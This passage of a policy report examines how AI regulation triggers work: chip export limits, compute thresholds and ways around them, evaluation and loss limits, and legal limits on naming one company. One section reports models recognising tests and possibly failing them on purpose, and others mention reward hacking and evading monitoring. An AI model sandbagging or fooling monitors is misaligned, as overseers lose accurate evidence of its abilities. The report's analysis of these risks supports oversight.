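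The 50 percent rule makes compliance harder for exporters. Under the separate-entity test, they can look up a customer on a list. The 50 percent rule also covers unlisted firms because of who owns them, and an exporter that ships to one is liable even if it made an honest mistake. An exporter that doesn't know who owns a customer has to find out, use an exception or apply for a license.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. The bureau suspended it on 10 November 2025 for a year, and in November 2026 extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the US-China trade truce. The US government gave up a workable fix, at least temporarily, for reasons unrelated to whether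 it worked. For now, a listed company can again have a separate subsidiary that the list doesn't cover, although it can't lawfully use the subsidiary as a front for its own purchases.

### Chips built to fit the limit

The clearest case of a company designing a product to fall outside a technical limit is Nvidia's. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded two limits at once. One was a performance score, which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The limit was 4,800. The other was the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score was

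312 × 16 = 4,992

and its connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. A chip had to reach both limits to need a license, so Nvidia could escape by lowering either number. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but a connection of 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it did the same with its next chip, the H100, and called the slower-connected version the H800.

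This was lawful, and Nvidia said openly that the A800 met the government's test. The chips' slow connections were mostly a problem for Nvidia's customers, because large training runs need chips to exchange data constantly. DeepSeek's engineers reduced the problem by writing software to manage the connections, and trained their V3 model, the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the department dropped the connection-speed limit, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the rule, and the A800 and H800 were now covered. It also added a measure of performance per square millimeter of chip, to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many small chips. The change did not recover the chips Nvidia had already sold.

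Nvidia then built the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the new rule would have covered a chip of its size. The H20 was much slower at training but had fast memory, which makes it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia directly that it needed a license for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for unsold stock and orders it could not cancel. The government agreed to grant licenses again that summer, but designing a product for a published limit can be expensive when officials can also act outside it.

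### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't import chips may be able to rent them in a third country. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a license for advanced chips that the exporter knows will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from using foreign data centers to get around the limits on shipping chips.

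The threshold is a combined performance score of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach it. At full speed, they would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations and more than four years to perform 10^26.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several provisions that make the rule harder to avoid:

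- A customer counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, so renting through a subsidiary in Singapore doesn't help.
- The threshold applies to linked data centers together. An operator can't escape it by dividing the chips among buildings that share work over a network.
- The rule also covers a data center that takes on Chinese customers after it has bought the chips.

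A company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centers. But it would have trouble using them for one large training run, because the connections needed to make this practical might also make the data centers "linked." Ordinary use, such as answering customers' questions, is easier to divide among them.

### Getting the same ability from less training

Most AI laws with a compute threshold apply to models, not chips, and developers have more ways to stay below a limit on training operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute some common techniques could save. They include distillation from a stronger "teacher" model, extra inference, and model expansion, which adds untrained parameters to a smaller trained model so that the larger one doesn't have to be trained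 from scratch.

| Technique | Saving in training compute | Cost to the developer | Proposed legal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Up to about 10 times | Needs a stronger model to copy | Cover the new model if its teacher was above the threshold, or use a threshold ten times lower |
| Model expansion | 20 to 76 percent | Needs a smaller finished model | Lower the EU threshold for such models to between 2 and 5 × 10^24 |
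| More inference, for most tasks | About 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it to the count |
| More inference, for mathematics and coding | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1 million times more computation per answer | The same, though harder to enforce |

The tenfold figure for distillation is an upper estimate, based partly on comparisons of model size rather than training compute. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos use, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute to match ordinary ones. That reduction would still bring a model from 2 × 10^25 FLOP down to 8 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold.

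A developer could also train a powerful teacher model, keep it private, and sell only a smaller model that learned from it. In California, training the teacher with more than 10^26 operations would still make Alder a frontier developer, but Alder wouldn't owe a public report on the smaller model its customers would use.

Developers do distill models, including other companies' models. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* covered allegations that the two Chinese companies had trained newer models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Even if the allegations are true, both companies had a good reason unrelated to compute thresholds, because copying a leading model reduces the chips and research they need.

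New York's legislators tried the first proposed fix for distillation in their original RAISE Act, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. This rule is easier to apply than a lower threshold for every distilled model, which would gradually become the normal threshold because so many developers now use some distillation.

Putting more computation into each answer saves the most training, but the expense recurs with every answer. If a model needs 1,000 times its usual computation, an answer that used to cost one cent costs ten dollars. A company with millions of users couldn't afford that for everyday questions, but someone who wants to break into one hospital's network might pay it, so the cost does little to deter the misuse that worries regulators most.

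Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra computation used to answer requests into an equivalent amount of training. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use 10^11 FLOP per request, and its developer raises this to 10^14. The thousandfold increase is equivalent to about 100 times more training, so the law would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. But the developer of an open-weight model doesn't control how much computation users spend on an answer. A regulator would do better to test what a user with a large budget can get out of such a model.

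There is no public evidence that a developer has used any of these techniques to escape an AI law. Companies adopted longer reasoning because it gave better answers. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train, but the company has asked for a lower threshold, which it probably wouldn't do if it were trying to avoid the existing one. Still, the lack of known cases is weak evidence, because governments have hardly looked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check that developers haven't circumvented a compute threshold. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that such a threshold adds to the reasons companies already have for reducing compute, and this could be true even if no company ever wrote down avoiding the AI Act as a goal.

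### Dividing the work

A developer can also use all the compute it wants but divide it so that no single part looks large, for example by spreading one training run over several cloud companies. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a large bank payment into small ones so that the bank won't report it. Dividing the compute wouldn't change the developer's legal position in the EU or California, where the law counts the total compute used to train a model. It would only hide the total, so a developer that failed to report it would be evading the law.

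Seferis and Fist think cloud companies could detect most such attempts if they verified their customers' identities, kept records of large jobs and shared them with a central body. Cloud companies already collect much of this information, but sharing it across borders would require political agreement. Seferis and Fist aim to stretch a secret training run to three years or more, by which time the leading models would be more advanced, but they don't expect to make evasion impossible.

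Several companies could lawfully divide the work. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies Alder One becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. If three firms improve the model in turn and each uses 30 percent, they nearly double the compute behind it, but none becomes a provider unless the Commission adds their contributions together. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a rule that would add them, and would count fine-tuning once the total passes 15 percent of the original training compute, in one round or several. They chose that figure because a scaling law predicts that 14.4 percent more training reduces a model's prediction error by 2 percent, about the smallest improvement researchers can reliably distinguish from chance. They acknowledge that some methods have greatly improved a model with less than 1 percent more compute.

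Finally, a developer can train several smaller models and have them work together. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* gives the "Mixture of Agents" approach as an example. If Alder trained six models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP each, it would use as much compute as it did for Alder One, but every model would be below the EU's threshold. Each answer would then require running several models, and all six may lack a skill that one large model would have learned. To prevent this kind of avoidance, a law could count the combined training compute of all the models in a product, or of all the models a developer trains in a year. No company has publicly said that it combined models to stay below a compute threshold.

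### Subsidiaries and partners

Alder, which has revenue of $4 billion, could try to escape a size trigger by moving its AI research into a subsidiary with no sales. California's SB 53 prevents this by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same owner.

Revenue thresholds are harder to apply when a company works through a partner. Suppose that Alder pays Oak, an independent laboratory with revenue of $100 million, to train its next model, and takes a 30 percent stake in Oak without controlling it. Oak is then a frontier developer but not a large one, so it doesn't have to publish a safety framework. But because Alder lacks control, Oak might raise its prices, sell the model to Alder's competitors or be bought by one of them. Legislators could close the gap by counting the revenue of any company that pays for most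 of a training run, or by using a lower ownership threshold, such as the 20 percent in the Pentagon's DeepSeek ban.

No AI developer is publicly known to have restructured itself to avoid a size trigger. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and reorganizing a multibillion-dollar company would probably cost far more than writing a safety framework. Developers could have more reason to restructure if size triggers come to impose heavier duties, such as the licensed outside reviews in the FRONTIER Act.

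### Tests and permissions

A model can perform worse in a capability test than it would in real use, whether or not its developer intended this. Weak testing is easy, but misrepresenting the results is legally risky. SB 53, for instance, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models.

Deployers can avoid an affordance rule by dividing permissions among several agents. Suppose a hospital must supervise any agent that can both read patient records and use the internet. It could give one agent access to the records and another access to the internet, then let the two exchange messages. Each agent would comply, but together they could send a patient's file to a stranger. The hospital would save the cost of a supervisor but take on the risk the rule was meant to prevent. A drafter can fix this by treating agents that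 exchange information as one system, as the Commerce Department did with linked data centers.

A hospital could also keep the supervisor and have that person approve hundreds of actions an hour without reading them. This workaround is harder to fix by changing a definition. A regulator would have to look at how long approvals take and how often the supervisor rejects an action.

### Anti-avoidance clauses

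Legislators can't foresee every way to avoid a rule, so some laws prohibit avoidance in general terms. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime for a customer to split up a transaction to prevent the report, even if the money is legitimate. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on the largest online platforms, prohibits a company from dividing up its services to stay below the law's size thresholds. The articles of the AI Act that set the 10^25 threshold contain no similar clause.

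An anti-avoidance clause would deal with the clearest abuses, such as a developer splitting a model in two a week before release. But these clauses generally depend on the company's purpose. Nvidia's purpose was obvious because the A800 was an A100 with a slower connection and had no other reason to exist. A developer that distills a model can truthfully say that the smaller version is cheaper to run. A regulator would need internal documents to prove otherwise, and a careful company wouldn't write them.

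Aggregation rules work better when motives are mixed, because a regulator that adds up the compute of a teacher model and its student, or the revenue of a company and its affiliates, doesn't have to prove why anyone separated them. But these rules also affect companies with innocent reasons for their structure, and somebody has to trace every connection.

For cases that neither kind of clause covers, a law can let officials designate a model or company individually, as the European Commission can do below the compute threshold and the US government did with the H20. This makes it risky to design a product to fall just within the limit, because doing so no longer guarantees that the rule won't apply. It also makes the law less predictable for companies that weren't trying to avoid it. Designation helps only if officials find out about the model. Nvidia advertised its chips, so the government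 knew their speed, but a developer that trains a model privately may be the only one who knows how much compute it used or what the model can do.

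## Whether the trigger can be measured

Even an honest developer may not know exactly how much compute its model took. Alder has to decide whether to count the compute used for post-training, for failed runs, for generating training data with other models, and for training the older models it reused.

### What counts as training compute

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting nearly everything a developer spends on building a model, including discarded versions. Developers often train several versions and keep the best, so the rejected ones helped to produce the final model. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, recommends leaving discarded versions out. Casper and colleagues think this would let companies omit a large part of their work from the count.

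They would exclude the compute behind models and datasets that anyone can download free, partly because the amount may be unknown. But they would still count the compute behind anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months. Otherwise Alder could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start counting from zero. They would also exclude work that only makes a model safer, such as training it to refuse criminal requests, so that a company's precautions don't push it over a threshold. The developer would have to justify this exclusion in writing, since much safety work also makes a model more useful.

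Suppose that Alder builds another model, Alder Three, and keeps these accounts:

| Item | Operations | Count of the final model's own training | Count under Casper and colleagues' principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 6.5 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Post-training for general skills | 1 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Training to refuse dangerous requests | 10^23 | Yes | No |
| Synthetic data written by a larger Alder model | 1.2 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
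| Abandoned run | 1.8 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| Training of another company's free model, which Alder used to sort its data | 5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| **Total** | | **7.6 × 10^24** | **1.05 × 10^25** |

Alder Three is 24 percent below the EU's threshold by one count and 5 percent above it by the other, and neither count involves any dishonesty by Alder.

Reused models can make an even bigger difference. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. That figure left out the cost of training a reasoning model in the company's R1 series, even though V3 was trained partly on that model's outputs. Casper and colleagues use this case to show how counting costs narrowly can make a very capable model look cheap.

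One proposal is to set separate thresholds for money and compute, either of which would bring a model under the rule. Data written by a model is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while data written by people is expensive and takes none, so a company could stay under a single threshold by switching between them. Money is also easier to audit when a developer buys answers from another company's model, because the developer has an invoice but may not know how much compute the answers took.

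Continual learning, in which a model keeps training on new data after its release, is harder to account for because the total amount of computation is never final. Suppose Alder gives 200 hospitals their own copies of a model, and each copy uses 10^22 operations to learn from local use. No single copy has changed much, but together they have used 2 × 10^24 operations, and a law would have to specify whether to add them up. Casper and colleagues leave open how to treat closely related models, but suggest that lawmakers may prefer to regulate the developer or the whole family of models.

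### Estimating the total

The European Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate compute. One uses the model's design, as in the formula based on parameters and tokens. The other uses the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run actually achieved. Take 5,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for 50 days, or 4.32 million seconds. At 40 percent utilization the total is

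5,000 × (4.32 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP

At 50 percent it is 1.08 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold. The guidelines accept any method the provider believes is accurate within 30 percent, so if a provider reports 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Errors of this size matter for any model near the threshold, but not for a small chatbot or the very largest models.

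Developers supply the figures, and outsiders' guesses can be poor, as Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's smaller training runs showed. A cloud company can confirm how many chips Alder rented, but it can't tell whether one week's work went into an abandoned version of Alder Three or into unrelated research. Casper and colleagues would therefore require an itemized report, like financial accounts, in which the developer explains its estimates and exclusions. An auditor could then check the items against Alder's internal records.

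### What a capability test can miss

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, by choosing its instructions, tools and number of attempts, or by training it further. Poor elicitation can hide an ability and distort the apparent rate of progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures. On three of them, models that reason at length have improved two to three times as fast as models that don't. The fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not been training their models for such conditions, though it had only about a year of data on earlier models.

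Companies' comparisons with their rivals have a similar problem. On Anthropic's internal capability index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. But as 机器之心 points out, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's model in its public one, so the setup may explain part of the gap. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that researchers at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, suspect some models gain more than others from writing longer answers. If so, how models rank could depend on how much a tester lets them write.

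Even a well-run test covers only part of what an attacker has to do. The threat simulations described by the Frontier Model Forum come closest to a real attack, but they are slow. Most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can mark, and models are better at these than at tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Breaking into a hospital's computer systems takes both kinds of ability. A program can check whether a model found a software flaw, but not whether it chose the right employee to deceive. A high score for finding flaws could therefore overstate the danger.

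The MMLU benchmark, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, has become too easy. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on it in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Understanding AI notes that companies have since stopped reporting the score, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors and a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent.

A saturated test can still show that a model is capable, but not how capable. METR estimates a model's "time horizon," the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, but the upper end of the confidence interval was 60 hours, because METR had few tasks left that the model couldn't do. Time horizons had been doubling about every four months, so the difference between 12 and 60 hours equals about nine months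 of progress.

In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Calibrating longer tasks also takes a lot of expert time. If two experts each attempt 50 tasks that take 32 hours, they need 3,200 hours in total, and the next models may pass the test before they finish. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had already warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role governments and companies expected.

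### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use. Iyer (2026), in *Pacing will look great in most worlds*, collects figures on this from developers' own reports and from UK government tests:

- GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original real-world sessions the figure was 0.76 percent.
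- Claude Fable 5.2 mentioned the possibility of a test in 33.8 percent of samples.
- For Claude Opus 4.6, unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. But when testers asked afterwards, the share of tests it identified rose from 12.5 to 45.5 percent.

The companies used different tests, so these figures do not show that Fable recognizes tests more often than Astra. The Opus result is the most worrying for regulators because it suggests that counting a model's remarks can greatly understate how often it recognizes a test. Without writing down any reasoning, Astra can also solve mathematics problems that take a person about half an hour, so its written reasoning is an incomplete record.

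A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested affects some capability tests more than others. A model can't fake breaking into a test network, but it could fail on purpose, so a success is much better evidence than a failure. A rule that exempts models for failing a test relies on the weaker evidence. Testers can reduce the risk of deliberate failure by fine-tuning the model to succeed at the task, but only if the developer gives them enough access.

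Even when evaluators have access, the public may not be able to check their results. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

### One number for capability

A law could avoid depending on any single benchmark by using an index. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which grew out of the combined scale that Ho and colleagues built. It combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The index uses item response theory, a method from human exams. For each model and benchmark,

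expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If C equals D, the model should score 50 percent. If α is 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88 percent, and a model one unit below it should score 27 percent. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the scores at once, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

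A model's capability score has a margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a confidence interval from 151.54 to 158.38. If a law applied to models scoring above 155, nobody could be confident which side of the threshold Gemini 3 Pro was on.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection that no scale of AI capability has meaningful units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on a thermometer, but the size of a unit on the ECI comes from the curve σ, which Epoch AI chose because it is conventional. With α at 1, rising from 27 to 50 percent on a benchmark counts as one unit, and so does rising from 88 to 95 percent. Nothing outside the formula shows that these are equal gains in ability, and other curves can fit the scores just as well.

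Other measures have the same problem. Lewis points out that if each extra hour of METR's time horizon counted as an equal gain, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. Designers also tend to choose benchmarks that separate the current leading models, so switching benchmarks can make it look as if the models have changed.

However, Lewis accepts that scores usually put models in roughly the right order. That is enough for a simple threshold, such as a rule covering any model at least as capable as GPT-5, because it doesn't depend on the size of a unit. The objection is much stronger against rules that use distances or rates. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, one threshold is met when overall progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently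 meet" this threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. "Twice as fast" is meaningful only on a scale with equal units, so Anthropic and Cotra could agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

Scores also depend on who runs the index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's internal version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Its scores therefore can't be compared directly with the public ones, and outsiders can't reproduce them.

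### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers agree on "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which can be measured without a set of exam questions. No developer would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone.

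To measure loss, a developer runs the model on text it has not seen. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss for that step is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p is 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if p is 0.9, it is 0.11. The average over a long text is the log-perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI measured log-perplexity on its own code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

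Loss is useful to a regulator because it is one number, it takes much longer to saturate than an exam, and a developer knows it before the later stages of training begin. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. But regulators would have to enforce a limit quickly. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's log-perplexity had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. OpenAI's newest internal model is at 0.732, so at that rate the company would reach a limit of 0.70 in about two and a half months.

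Loss is difficult to compare across companies because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure it on their own data, and because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose that two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the page into 250 tokens and the other into 200 larger ones, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in how text is divided between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a single test set for all companies. The set would have to stay secret, or developers could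 train on it.

### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. One is that it doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. 机器之心 reports the figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index:

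| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. In an essay quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound."

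Kaplan also argues that developers could make their loss look worse with little downside. Customers don't choose models for their low loss, so a company could change the end of pretraining in ways that raise the figure without hurting the finished product. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss on any text containing one, because −ln(0) is infinite, but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors who read the training code would catch this trick, but they are less sure about a company that switches to a different training objective for its own reasons.

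By contrast, Kaplan thinks a company that wanted a low capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie about its tests. This argument is persuasive for products on sale but weaker for unreleased models, which Pachocki and Kaplan most want to limit, because no customer would notice if a company tested one badly. Kaplan therefore wants outside evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to that of employees.

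The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push companies toward smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task, and Anthropic uses thousands of training environments where this could happen. Four recent Claude models did better on Anthropic's automated checks for misaligned behavior as the pretrained model got stronger, scoring 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower is better. This evidence is thin because it covers only four models from one company. Kaplan also concedes that the best-scoring model, Fable 5.2, was the most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

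OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that a model with lower loss can do more without writing down its reasoning and so is harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that monitor it to improve too.

The two companies' positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements," and acknowledged that loss doesn't reflect later training. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, alongside a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up research. Larsen and colleagues support even a simple loss limit, but warn that companies would keep finding better training methods under it, so a company could catch up very quickly if the limit ended or the company broke it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes the same concern to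 Anthropic.

### Tracing an owner or a model's origin

Even when a rule names a vendor, it can be hard to check whom the rule covers. The Pentagon's DeepSeek ban also applies to any company in which High Flyer, DeepSeek's owner, holds at least 20 percent. Suppose High Flyer has 21 of the 100 shares in an American start-up. If the start-up sells 15 new shares to other investors, High Flyer's stake falls to about 18 percent, and this part of the ban no longer applies, even though the product is the same. A contractor would have to check the share register again before each purchase, and the register may not show who controls a shell company that holds shares.

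If a supplier denies that its product contains DeepSeek's weights, an investigator may be able to check by comparing the two sets of weights. Training normally starts from random weights, so two separately trained models are unlikely to match closely. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derived model stays much closer to its original. A supplier could disguise a copy by reordering the model's internal units, which rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so the investigator needs a comparison that ignores order.

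The results can still be disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied building on Qwen. A figure like this means little until someone has measured how strongly unrelated models of similar design correlate.

Investigators without access to the weights have to rely on the model's behavior. In 2024, Chinese researchers noticed that Llama 3-V, a model from a group of Stanford students, could read ancient characters on bamboo strips. The researchers had trained their own model to do this on unpublished data. Two of the students apologized, and the group withdrew the model. Few cases will have such a distinctive clue. Asking a model who made it is unreliable, because a developer can train it to give any name, and a model that learned from another's outputs may give the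 wrong name by accident.

Distillation is the hardest case, because the new model has its own weights and only its answers resemble the teacher model's. That resemblance may instead come from training on web pages that quote the teacher. A clause covering products that contain DeepSeek's weights is therefore enforceable if an investigator can get the product's weights file. Enforcing a clause that covers models distilled from DeepSeek would usually depend on the supplier's records.

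### Company accounts and system permissions

Revenue is the easiest of these quantities to check, because companies already keep accounts and auditors examine them. Spending on AI is less certain. If Fir, the phone maker, uses the same chips to train its assistant and to improve its cameras, someone has to decide how to divide the cost between the two. A year's figures are also final only after the year ends, and a trigger that includes planned spending relies on the company's budget.

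A deployer can look up a system's list of permissions at any time, but the list may be wrong, as Anthropic found when its supposedly offline tests reached the internet. An inspector can check it by trying to make the system open an outside website or change a dummy patient record. This check requires no knowledge of the model, but it shows only what the system could reach on the day of the inspection.

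| Trigger | When someone can measure it | Main source of error | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Before purchase, and again when ownership or suppliers change | Hidden owners; renamed or distilled models | Company registers; copied weights, with access to the file |
| Training compute | Roughly before training; more exactly afterwards | What to count; up to 30 percent either way under the EU guidelines | Chip use, through cloud companies; the full count only with internal records |
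| Measured capability | Pretraining loss during training; most abilities only after it | Weak elicitation, saturated tests and models that recognize tests | Released models, by testing them; private ones only with the developer's cooperation |
| Developer size | Yearly, after the accounts close | Dividing shared costs between AI and other work | Revenue, through audited accounts; AI spending less easily |
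| Affordances | At any time after setup | Wrong settings and forgotten passwords | Actual access, by inspecting and testing the deployed system |

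## Whether a government may single out one company

Officials may not be free to write a rule for one company alone, even when they know which company made a model. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), put generality first among the qualities law needs. Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court gave a practical reason for generality in 1949. Officials who must impose an unreasonable burden on everyone in the same position will face wide opposition, which they may avoid if they can pick out a few targets. Legislators who were angry with Alder, for example, would think harder about a costly duty if it also fell on every other company that trains models above 10^25 FLOP.

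### Bills of attainder

The US Constitution enforces part of this principle by prohibiting bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. The English Parliament had used them to condemn its opponents to death. A company that challenges a law on this ground has to show that the law both singles it out and punishes it. Courts ask whether the burden resembles a traditional punishment, such as banishment or exclusion from a profession, whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether legislators meant to punish.

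Naming someone is therefore not enough to make a law unconstitutional. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a law about the papers and tapes of former President Nixon, whom it called "a legitimate class of one." But in 1965 it had struck down a law that made it a crime for members of the Communist Party to serve as union officers. The Court held that Congress could bar dangerous people from those posts, but only by describing the danger in general terms and letting courts decide who fit the description, a pattern that a capability trigger follows.

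Courts have generally applied the ban only to legislatures, so a company named by an official rather than by Congress has to rely on other protections.

### Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok

In December 2017 Congress banned federal agencies from using any product of Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. Kaspersky sued, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it in November 2018. Antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects, and the court accepted that Congress was trying to keep the Russian government from exploiting that access. Kaspersky had lost the federal government as a customer but could still sell to everyone else. The burden only had to be proportionate enough that it did not look like a disguised punishment, and the court did not require Congress to choose the mildest effective measure.

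Huawei challenged a broader ban, a 2018 law that named Huawei and ZTE and barred agencies from buying their equipment or contracting with companies that relied heavily on it. A federal judge in Texas upheld the law in February 2020, reasoning that nobody has a constitutional right to government contracts and that Huawei could still do business with private customers.

The TikTok law of April 2024 went beyond government purchasing by prohibiting American companies from distributing or hosting the app, which had about 170 million U.S. users, unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim that the law was a bill of attainder, partly because TikTok could keep operating under a new owner. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025 but considered only freedom of speech. It found that TikTok's size, the data it collects and China's potential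 control over it justified treating it differently from other platforms, and it warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate analysis.

The same law has a general trigger for other apps under a foreign adversary's control. Before the law applies to one of them, the President must find that the app poses a significant threat, give public notice and report to Congress. The law did not require these steps for TikTok because Congress had named it, although the government had negotiated with the company over security for years.

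All three companies had owners or headquarters in a country the United States treats as an adversary, and the courts relied heavily on that fact. The cases would probably help the government defend the DeepSeek restrictions, but they offer much less support for naming an American company.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

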